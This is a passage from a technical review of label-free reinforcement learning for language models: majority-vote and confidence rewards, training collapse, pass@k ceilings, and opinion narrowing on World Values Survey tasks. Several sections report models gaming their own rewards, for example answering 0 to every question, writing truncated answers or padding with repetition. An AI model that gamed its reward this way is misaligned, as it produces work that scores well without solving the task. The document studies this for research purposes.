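Longer runs look much worse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems from the DAPO dataset and tested it on AIME and AMC. Training on majority votes initially matched or beat training on true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the rewards became less accurate and test scores fell.

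Sharpening removes the scattered errors that made early rewards accurate. Once a wrong answer makes up 99% of the samples, nearly every sample wrongly gets a reward of 1.

He and colleagues then varied four training settings for each of five intrinsic rewards. For majority voting, they found:

- **Updates per batch of samples:** Updating the model after each prompt in a batch of 64, without drawing new samples, caused collapse within 20 steps. One update for the whole batch was the most stable choice.
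- **Samples per problem:** The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16. It lasted the full epoch with eight or fewer.
- **Sampling temperature:** Low temperatures made the labels unstable. A high temperature delayed the decline but lowered the peak score.
- **Drift penalty:** A β of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

The effect of sample count is surprising, because more samples make each vote more reliable, but He and colleagues think that more samples also strengthen the push towards the majority answer. The weak effect of the penalty is less surprising, because by the formula above, a β of 0.005 lets an optimized step multiply the majority answer's odds by e^200.

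Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four epochs. Engineering choices moved the collapse by hundreds of steps but did not prevent it. This supports a narrower conclusion than the abstract's, which attributes the timing to the model rather than to engineering choices. Self-certainty was an exception. It did not collapse in the runs with a drift penalty and stayed stable with every number of samples tested, though it also improved little.

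The starting model mattered too. Reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already trained on worked reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so larger models were not always more stable.

He et al. propose that a model's time to collapse can predict how much it would gain from training on true answers. They define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Among seven models, those that collapsed later generally gained more, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They say the test needs no labels, but they calculate reward accuracy by comparing the rewards with true answers. A version without labels would need a different sign of collapse.

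### Three kinds of failure

The five rewards failed in three ways:

- **Gradual decline:** Models trained on majority votes or self-certainty got worse slowly and did not collapse within one epoch.
- **Ever shorter answers:** Sequence probability falls with every extra token, so the model learned to write overly brief responses.
- **Repetition:** Token entropy and average log-probability reward predictable text, so the model padded its responses by repeating itself.

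In the last two cases, the model produced text that scored well without solving the problem. He et al. suggest correcting sequence probability for length, but averaging over tokens would encourage padding instead.

Gradual decline isn't necessarily mild in the long run. Majority voting can eventually produce a much stranger failure.

### The same answer to every question

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes with 32 samples per problem, using three training sets, and tested it on AIME and AMC problems outside them. With each training set, the model's accuracy peaked at about double its starting level. With two of them, that peak matched the one from training on true answers.

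Accuracy on the third, DAPO, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped at the same time. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions. When asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculates that the solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derives the right formula and again answers 0. Because all of its samples end in 0, they all receive full reward.

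Shafayat and colleagues explain that answering 0 to every question is optimal under a majority-vote reward, because the model then always agrees with itself. Learning to do this may be easier than learning to solve hard problems.

The convergence theorem implies that each problem keeps its own initial majority answer, so a model that usually answered 68.4 to a problem would end up always giving that answer. Accuracy would level off at the score of the initial majority vote. Changing every answer to 0 violates the theorem's assumption that majorities stay the same, so sharpening on each problem separately can't explain the most severe form of collapse.

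This collapse plausibly happens because the model uses the same weights for every problem. The push towards answering 0 is the same on each problem, so it would add up across a batch, while errors specific to one problem would cancel out. The shared weights that let a model correct its answers to unseen problems could then also spread the habit of answering 0 to all of them. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* predicts a similar effect for errors that recur across problems, but its experiments end too early to observe this kind of collapse.

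### Preventing collapse

He et al. found that small training sets avoid collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems. The runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the runs with different random seeds, training on 32 problems was again stable and training on 512 again collapsed. Training directly on the 40 AMC test problems was also stable, and it improved scores on AIME as well.

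There are two explanations, and both could be true. One, suggested by He and colleagues, is that a small training set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had drifted about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. Shafayat and colleagues, who saw the same stability when training on 30 AIME problems, suggest that the updates fade because, once all the samples for a problem agree, they get the same reward and produce no further change. A large training set keeps supplying problems on which the samples still disagree.

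Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies for larger sets. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set. Labels for about 170 problems, 1% of DAPO, were enough because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test.

The second remedy was to take the labels from the starting model's votes and never update them. Always answering 0 then no longer earns the reward on the sucrose question, because its label stays the same. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found that although fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, they produced updates that captured much less of what the model would learn from true answers.

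The third approach was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which the researchers could choose without labels by looking for large majorities among the model's answers. The model remained stable for three epochs and performed about as well as one trained on the full set with true answers. The subset had more than 5,000 problems, so a training set doesn't have to be tiny to avoid collapse for a while.

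The paraphrase method described earlier may also help. Zhang and colleagues, who developed it, report that results on three Qwen models trained on MATH declined sharply with ordinary voting but stayed stable with voting across paraphrases. A model that answers 0 to every question and every paraphrase would still earn full reward, though the method may make that strategy harder to find.

### A more favourable theory

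Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about repeated self-training in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. In their setup, the model scores pairs of its own responses by log-probability, trains on the differences, and then serves as both scorer and reference for the next round. They argue that a single round can fail if the starting model is poor, but that the starting model's effect shrinks exponentially over repeated rounds.

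By a poor starting model, they mean an unconfident one. They measure this with κ₀, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. If that response always has a probability of 1%, κ₀ is 100. Training on a prompt succeeds if the final model gives its own most likely response a probability above 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen tolerance. After T rounds with n examples each, their bound is

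failure rate ≲ (1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The symbol ≲ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. c is the lowest probability the model assigns to its most likely response on any prompt in any round. γ is the smallest difference in log-probability between that response and the second most likely one.

The assumptions are similar in spirit to those of the convergence theorem for voting:

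| | Theorem for majority voting | Guarantee for self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 for the majority answer, 0 for others | Log-probability of the response |
| Stability | The majority answer never changes | The top response always keeps a minimum probability and lead |
| Updates | Each covers a fixed share of the distance to the optimum | The model can represent the optimum, and each round has enough examples |
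| Conclusion | The initial majority answer takes over | The model's own top response takes over |

Neither result requires the winning response to be correct. A model that becomes almost certain of a wrong answer counts as a success in Fu and colleagues' analysis. Their theorem is therefore consistent with the evidence of collapse, and it doesn't explain why self-training would improve accuracy. It describes much the same process as sharpening, with decisiveness as the goal.

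The claim about overcoming a poor start is also weaker than it sounds. The definition of c includes the starting model, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, and only the second shrinks with more rounds. Going from one round to infinitely many can at most halve the bound.

For long responses, the bound may be useless. If the top response has 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its total probability is about 2 in 100 trillion. Leaving aside γ, δ and the omitted factors, n would have to exceed roughly 50 trillion before the bound fell below 100%.

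Fu and colleagues present their theory as an explanation of self-rewarding language models. In the original method, these models judge the quality of their own responses, but the theory replaces that judgment with log-probability. A model can judge a response to be bad even if it was likely to produce that response, so neither theorem covers the self-rewarding methods that He and colleagues left out.

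## Does the model gain any new ability?

On current evidence, models mostly don't gain new abilities from intrinsic rewards. These rewards usually make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve with enough attempts, and they often make its rarer correct answers harder to find. The main test compares how often a model solves a problem in one attempt with how often at least one of many attempts succeeds.

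### One attempt and many

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sample is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first on 40% of attempts and the second on 2%. Its pass@1 is 21% and its pass@256 is 99.7%, because it almost always solves even the second problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training then raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 more than doubles, to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50%. The untrained model scores higher when both models get five or more attempts.

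By contrast, the model would gain a new ability if training raised its chance of solving the second problem on each attempt from one in a million to 5%, which would raise pass@256 from about 0.03% to nearly 100%. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so "new" here means out of reach before training in any realistic number of attempts.

Luck can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. On GPQA, with four options per question, 16 random guesses would include it 99% of the time. Coding problems are a better measure, because a program is unlikely to pass a thorough set of tests by accident.

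A falling pass@k also doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out. A model that learned to solve three new problems and lost the ability to solve ten others would have a lower pass@k.

### What happens with intrinsic rewards

In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on majority votes over the MATH training problems. They also tried a variant that rewards novelty. Each cell in the table shows pass@1 followed by pass@16.

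| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | Majority vote | Vote plus novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 75.4 / 86.9 | 80.0 / 93.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 12.1 / 23.2 | 20.7 / 47.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 17.5 / 39.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AMC | 39.3 / 75.2 | 42.5 / 75.2 | 51.4 / 80.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH-500 | 63.6 / 91.5 | 81.1 / 91.1 | 83.6 / 94.1 |
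| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | 12.0 / 39.4 | 16.7 / 37.6 | 26.0 / 51.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2025 | 8.2 / 30.8 | 15.6 / 35.9 | 21.6 / 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AMC | 38.7 / 77.6 | 53.6 / 74.0 | 55.5 / 86.1 |

Majority voting raised pass@1 in every row, but pass@16 rose in only one and fell in six. Training the 4B model on the AIME 2024 questions themselves made the effect starker. The trained model scored 16.7% on those questions with either one attempt or 16, so it always solved the same five problems and never solved the other 25. The untrained model solved nearly ten of the 30 within 16 attempts.

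Voting doesn't always narrow a model this way. When the 8B model trained on the MATH-500 questions, pass@16 rose slightly on all four mathematics benchmarks. Even then, the model mostly became more reliable, as pass@1 on MATH-500 rose by 22 points and pass@16 by only 0.4.

The novelty variant raised both measures in every row. Samples with the majority answer get a reward between 0.5 and 1, and the others get one between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, a sample gets a higher reward if its reasoning differs from the other samples' reasoning, so a minority answer can never get a higher reward than a majority answer. The method also adds a bonus for entropy and loosens a limit on how fast rare, high-scoring samples can gain probability. The improvement in pass@16 is impressive for a method without labels, but 16 attempts are too few to distinguish a new solution from one that the untrained model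 produces once in 50 tries.

Training on true answers can raise both pass@1 and pass@16. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports averages over six benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base. Training on true answers raised pass@1 from 31.3% to 45.6% and pass@16 from 63.3% to 70.2%, while majority voting raised pass@1 only to 32.7% and lowered pass@16 to 51.3%. The paper's own method, in which the model also checks its candidate answers when the vote is uncertain, reached 42.5% and 70.0%. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) likewise describes a label-free method whose pass@k stays close to that of training on true answers. The loss of variety therefore seems to be a property of plain majority voting, not of all label-free rewards.

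Confidence rewards narrowed models too. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on programming problems with four confidence rewards. The token-entropy reward peaked at 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% after 100 steps for training on real test results. By step 80, it had fallen behind training on test results at every number of attempts measured, with a pass@8 of 26.5% against 30.8%. Another reward, based on the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, lowered the model's pass@32 on AIME 2024 from 76.7% to 60.0% in 25 steps, a loss of five problems out of 30. With all four rewards, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer over the first 100 steps, which left little room for the long reasoning that hard problems need.

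He et al. argue in an appendix that training on majority votes does extend what a model can do. After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 68.1% of answers right in one attempt, while the untrained model got only 50.8% with a majority vote over 1,024 samples. They conclude that the trained model solves a broader range of problems. But a majority vote can miss right answers that pass@k would count. If the right answer makes up 30% of samples and a wrong one 40%, a vote over many samples will almost always fail, yet 13 attempts will include the right answer 99% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the untrained model was unable to produce the right answers. They also give the benchmark as AIME 2024, though 68.1% is the score that Zuo et al. reported for this model on AMC.

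### Finishing in time

A model's pass@k can also rise without better reasoning if its responses get shorter, because a response that hits the token limit before it reaches an answer counts as wrong.

*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) tests a reward equal to minus the response's length divided by the length limit. This reward ignores both the answer and the model's confidence. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, it raised Qwen3-8B's average over six benchmarks from 41.0% to 63.1%, slightly above the 62.6% reached by training on true answers. Pass@10 also rose, from 58.3% to 73.8%. Since a length penalty can produce this gain, a higher pass@k is not enough to show that a model has learned new mathematics.

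Most of that improvement was available without training. On MATH-500, doubling the token limit raised the untrained model's pass@10 from 84.4% to 93.7%, compared with 95.2% after training with the length penalty at the old limit. When Zhang, Cheng and Chu trained and tested with the longer limit, the penalty's gain in average pass@5 shrank from 18 points to 8. They suspect the penalty works largely by getting the model to answer before the cut-off.

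The same thing happens in training on true answers. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from and split each gain into three parts:

- **Finishing:** reaching an answer before the limit.
- **Reliability:** being right more often once finished.
- **Reach:** solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse.

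With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets.

This definition of reach could miss some new abilities, because it excludes any problem where the starting model ran out of tokens in even one of its eight attempts. But few of the problems that did count showed real gains. The trained models solved 144 physics problems that the starting model didn't, and only about five of those successes (3.5%) held up when Yang drew new samples or read the solutions.

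### The dispute over true answers

The best-known evidence for a ceiling also comes from models trained on true answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with the same models before this training, in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models caught up and then passed them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version.

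Lucky guesses don't explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model solved 25 such problems, and on 24 of them it reached the answer through sound reasoning at least once. The results for code, where guessing is much harder, followed the same pattern.

They also found that the starting model gave high probability to the trained model's responses, which suggests it could have written them itself. That check covered only two AIME problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested this more directly on 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, choosing the most likely token at each step, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples. The paper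 still attributes a modest improvement in reasoning to longer training.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests why trained models end up solving fewer problems. As training makes a model's answers less varied on questions it has solved, its answers to unsolved questions also become less varied, so it has fewer chances to find a solution.

Other studies have found exceptions to the ceiling. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang tested ProRL v2, a later model from the same line of work, at its own limit of 8,000 tokens and found that its whole gain in physics came from finishing more answers within the limit. On problems that both the original and trained models finished, the trained one was slightly more reliable.

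Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over five starting models, while ordinary training on true answers lowered it by 0.5. Their method first finds problems that the model solves rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, the model trains on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems before reinforcement learning resumes. The solutions give it successes to learn from where its own attempts would all have failed and produced no update. The result shows that training can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, but part of the gain comes from the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues found something similar with distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions. The distilled model outperformed the original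 at every number of attempts.

Access to tools may help as well. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave models up to 64 attempts at tasks that required several rounds of tool use. On the hardest category, training raised the share solved at least once from 77% to 81%, as the model gained five problems and lost one. On MATH-500, which the training didn't cover, the model gained three problems and lost three. The gain on the tool tasks is small, but a model could plausibly learn more when its actions return information it didn't have.

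The timing of reinforcement learning may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning only sharpened the model. The first result is evidence that reinforcement learning can sometimes widen the range of problems a model solves, though the original model might have solved the same problems if given more than 32 attempts.

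### Sharpening without training

If training only sharpens a model, sampling from a sharpened version of the untrained model should work about as well as training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole response to a power and rescales the results to sum to 1. Listing every possible response is infeasible, so the method repeatedly rewrites parts of a single response and accepts or rejects each change according to how probable the result is. They reported results on MATH-500 close to those of GRPO with true answers.

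Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in a later paper, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Power sampling raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points for three models, while training on true answers raised it by about 13 points for each. On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Power sampling also didn't help Qwen3-4B-Base solve more problems when it had eight attempts at each. The model solved 400 of the 500 MATH-500 problems with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling.

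Zhang, Lu and colleagues then examined what training had added. They let the untrained model write each response but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, almost as high as the trained model's 19.3%. Accuracy was 13.2% when they forced the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, and 14.7% when they kept that opening but used the untrained model's own top choice wherever the two models later differed.

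Training on true answers therefore changed a few of the model's decisions rather than only strengthening its existing first choices. The untrained model could continue from those changed decisions. The answers provided evidence about which decisions to change. An intrinsic reward has to rely on the model's own preferences instead, so it is more likely to be limited to sharpening.

The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Evidently, the trained model could no longer find some solutions that the untrained model could.

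### Why the starting model matters

Intrinsic rewards can bring out an ability only if the model's confidence helps identify the responses that use it. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, an entropy reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH from 40.6% to only 41.0%, while training on true answers raised it to 52.0%. Since true answers produced an 11-point gain, the model must have been able to produce better responses than it usually did, but its confidence didn't help identify them.

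Zhang, Cheng and Chu compared weak, medium and strong starting models. The weak model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got worse from the start with all five unsupervised rewards. The medium model, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, improved from 43.9% to at most 44.7% before collapsing, while training with true answers raised it to 47.4%. The strong models, two Qwen3 models, gained 10 and 22 points with the length penalty.

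This comparison probably exaggerates the role of reasoning ability. Much of the Qwen3 models' gain came from finishing within the limit, and the weak Llama model had little to gain from any reward in this setting. Even training with true answers raised its average only from 24.9% to 26.4%. Its pass@10 was 52.1%, so it could solve many more problems than it usually did, but neither kind of training made it solve them much more reliably.

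Qwen models can also start out too weak for a task. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own majority-vote answers to AIME 2025 questions, nearly all of which were wrong at the start. After training, its samples agreed almost completely, and its accuracy had fallen to zero.

Some Qwen models improve with almost any reward, including random rewards and even rewards for wrong answers (Shao et al., 2025). A random reward contains no information about which sample is better, so the improvement must come from something that training brings out regardless of the reward. A gain on such a model is therefore weak evidence that confidence or agreement identified good reasoning. A stronger experiment would also train the same model on random rewards as a control and repeat the test on another model family.

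Earlier training also matters. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested intrinsic rewards on instruction-tuned models, which have already been trained to follow requests, and found little improvement. One explanation that He and colleagues cite is that the early gains come from learning the right output format, which instruction-tuned models mostly use already. But some of the gains that Prabhudesai and colleagues found on instruction-tuned models were too large for formatting alone to explain.

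### Rewards from outside the model

An intrinsic reward has two limits. It can reinforce only what the model samples, and it can score those samples only by confidence or agreement. An external check removes only the second limit, which is why Yue and colleagues found a ceiling even when the reward was based on true answers.

Removing the second limit still matters a lot. If a correct solution turns up on average once in 10,000 attempts, a system that makes and checks that many has a good chance of finding it and can then train on it. A majority vote would discard it. The ceiling on intrinsic rewards therefore doesn't apply to AI mathematics as a whole, where systems can combine long searches with proof checkers and other tools.

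*JURY-RL* (2026) adds a check of this kind to majority voting by requiring a formal proof to confirm the answer that wins the vote. On all three models tested, the paper reports better results than both majority voting alone and training on true answers. The second result is more surprising, because even a perfect proof check could only match the answer key, so that advantage must come from some other part of the method.

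He et al. tested whether a model can check its own answers. They used Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 46 from 3, 7 and 25 takes some searching, but checking that 3 × 7 + 25 = 46 is easy. They trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles. Each model proposed an expression, then answered a second prompt asking whether the expression was correct, and that answer determined the reward.

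Both models did much better with this reward than with one based on log-probability. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy produced expressions that the check wrongly accepted. The verdicts' accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of truly correct expressions kept rising. With a confidence reward, performance usually falls and does not recover.

He and colleagues present this as evidence for external rewards, but only the model itself checked the arithmetic during training. The method also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B rose from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, whereas the base version learned with only one of them. The experiment shows that a self-generated reward can last longer when answers are easy to check. It does not show whether the model learned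 to solve puzzles it could not solve before, because the scores measure accuracy rather than pass@k.

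## What happens when people's values differ?

When people reasonably disagree about a question, a model's confidence in one answer is poor evidence that the answer is right for a particular person. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with three kinds of entropy minimization, which had raised mathematics scores by 15 to 18 points but left the score on individual values almost unchanged.

### The direct test

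The test uses the World Values Survey task described earlier. Each prompt contains 52 of one respondent's statements, four from each of 13 topics such as religion, migration and economics, and the model must pick another statement that this person would choose. Agarwal and colleagues trained the model without the answers on 70,200 of these prompts, covering 900 people, and tested it on 5,400 prompts about 200 other people.

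Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% before training. It scored 66.0% after entropy fine-tuning, 66.0% with the token-entropy reward and 66.3% with the log-probability reward. The largest gain is about 20 more correct predictions out of 5,400, which is within the margin of error.

The values test covered only one model, one benchmark and one family of rewards. It started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whereas the mathematics runs started from a model that had not been trained to follow instructions and scored poorly, so it had more to gain. That can't fully explain the difference in results, because Prabhudesai and colleagues' entropy reward also improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in mathematics, although they trained on the test questions.

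### What a score of 66% means

Jiang and colleagues built the dataset from the answers that 93,279 people in more than 70 countries gave to the survey's 253 questions. The "refined" version has separate statements for different strengths of opinion, such as feeling "very secure" or "quite secure". The "polar" version merges statements that differ only in strength.

They tested models on 800 people who were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of statements predicted correctly.

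| Method | Polar | Refined |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o, given demographics only | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o, given 200 of the person's statements | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, given 200 statements | 54.3 | 38.0 |
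| Llama-3.1-8B after training on labelled answers | 74.7 | 60.6 |

Agarwal and colleagues' scores are probably for the polar version, since 66% on the refined version would beat even the model trained on labels. If so, their untrained model did only about as well as a rule that gives everyone the world's most common answer. The comparison is rough because the people and questions differed between the two papers.

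Models make some use of information about a person. Giving GPT-4o 200 statements from the respondent raised its accuracy on religious values from 37.2% to 72.8%. Its accuracy on economic values stayed at about 58%, compared with 50% for random choice.

Training on labelled answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's polar score by 20 points. About half of that gain could come from learning the most common answer to each question, because the training data covered the same 253 questions as the test, with different respondents. The other ten points or so must come from using information about each respondent. A model can therefore score well above 66% on this dataset, at least when it is trained on labels.

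The flat scores for Agarwal and colleagues' two reinforcement learning methods may not be entirely due to the missing labels. They didn't include a labelled comparison on this task, but Ziaei (2026) later used labels on a similar one. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 9B to predict World Values Survey answers from short descriptions of the respondents. GRPO with a reward for matching the respondent's true answer raised accuracy only from 38.4% to 38.6%, while supervised fine-tuning on the survey raised it to 52.9%. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail on this kind of task even when the reward is correct.

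### Why confidence didn't help

Agarwal and colleagues think the model's confidence reflects broad values learned in pretraining, which don't help it predict what one person believes. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fully explain why the score stayed flat.

Sharpening can raise accuracy without new knowledge if it makes a model choose its preferred answer more consistently and that answer is usually right. Since the real score barely moved, the model was probably already choosing its preferred statement nearly every time, which would have left sharpening little to change. To improve further, the model would have had to prefer different statements for different people, and low entropy doesn't indicate which preferences to change.

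Majority voting has a related problem. It works in mathematics partly because correct solutions reach the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. On a contested question, such as whether religion should influence government, "yes" and "no" each form a consistent cluster, and the size of a cluster is no evidence of which answer a given person would choose.

The larger cluster may not match the majority view among the people the model serves, because it partly reflects how often each view appears in the training text. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models were closer to public opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt. This is only indirect evidence, since later training also shapes a model's opinions. If the model's majority differs from the population's, drawing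 more samples won't correct it. Wang and colleagues concluded that voting can't detect this kind of systematic error without outside supervision.

### From 60–40 to 97–3

Suppose 60% of a population holds view A and 40% holds view B, and a model reproduces this split when sampled. In He and colleagues' analysis of voting, each fully optimized step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), or about 2.72 when β is 1.

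| | Odds of A to B | Share giving A | Share giving B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| After one step | 4.1 | 80% | 20% |
| After two steps | 11.1 | 92% | 8% |
| After three steps | 30.1 | 97% | 3% |

After three steps, a view held by two people in five appears in about one response in 30. As in the earlier example, this assumes that each new policy becomes the reference for the next step.

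Voting may not even preserve the majority view. View B, the minority view, would win a first vote among nine samples about 27% of the time, and a full step would then make it more likely to win later votes than the majority view. The model could end up almost always expressing a view that most of the population rejects.

The formula from He et al. depends only on the votes, so it works equally well for opinions if a program can sort the responses into A and B. He et al. didn't apply it to opinions themselves.

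### When accuracy rises and views disappear

A model can fail by giving the wrong answer for a particular person, or by no longer expressing a range of views when that range was the right answer. Accuracy measures only the first failure, and it can improve as the range of views disappears.

In the 60–40 example, a model that gives each view as often as people hold it agrees with a randomly chosen person 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always gives view A agrees 60% of the time. A model therefore scores eight percentage points higher on this measure if it never gives the minority view.

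How much each failure matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who wants advice that fits their own beliefs needs a correct prediction about themselves. A researcher who wants to simulate a survey, or a reader who wants to know the range of opinion on a subject, needs the minority view to appear about as often as people hold it. Agarwal and colleagues tested only predictions about individuals, so we can't tell from their flat scores whether entropy minimization also narrowed the range of opinions the model expresses.

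### How much post-training narrows opinions

The best measurements of how a model's range of opinion narrows come from ordinary post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant using example responses, preference data and sometimes checked answers. These measurements are only indirect evidence about intrinsic rewards, but they show how easily the range can shrink.

Ziaei gave models descriptions of World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and had them predict each respondent's answers to six questions. Each description gave the person's age, sex, country and general outlook in about 60 words. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the respondents' real answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and a ratio of 0 means the model predicts the same answer for everyone.

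| Model | Accuracy | Spread relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base model | 50.3 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2 | 0.59 |
| After preference training | 49.7 | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning with checked answers | 50.6 | 0.60 |
| Preference-trained model, further trained on the survey | 57.9 | 0.50 |

Supervised fine-tuning halved the spread of answers and barely changed accuracy. Some of the lost spread was excess, because the base model's answers varied more than people's. But the base model's overall distribution of answers was also closer to people's than the fine-tuned model's was, so fine-tuning did more than remove excess variation. Reinforcement learning with checked answers, the stage most similar to the reasoning experiments in earlier sections, made little difference.

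Training on the survey itself raised accuracy by eight points and narrowed the answers further. The most accurate model kept 70–87% of the spread of answers in the Western, wealthy countries in the sample but only 11% in Nigeria. Always giving the most common answer for each country and question would have scored even higher, 63.2%, but with no variation. This is the same trade-off between accuracy and variation as in the 60–40 example.

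The narrowing was also hard to undo. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the most accurate model's answers and increased its spread from 0.50 to 0.51. Ziaei tried a GRPO reward designed to match the distribution of people's answers. The reward raised Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy by nine points but cut its spread from 0.73 to 0.21.

A model may still contain information about views that it rarely expresses. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo et al., 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew Research Center questions about economics. In one test, the models answered as individual members of the public, and the researchers counted how often each answer appeared. In the other, the models estimated the percentage of people who would give each answer.

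The table shows the average error, measured as the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the public's. Lower is better.

| Model pair | Answering as individuals: base → post-trained | Estimating percentages: base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 → 0.458 | 0.236 → 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 → 0.372 | 0.278 → 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 → 0.427 | 0.223 → 0.185 |

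Post-training made all three models worse at reproducing the range of opinion, but made two better at describing it. The post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans by about a factor of two, while the base models understated them by about 30%.

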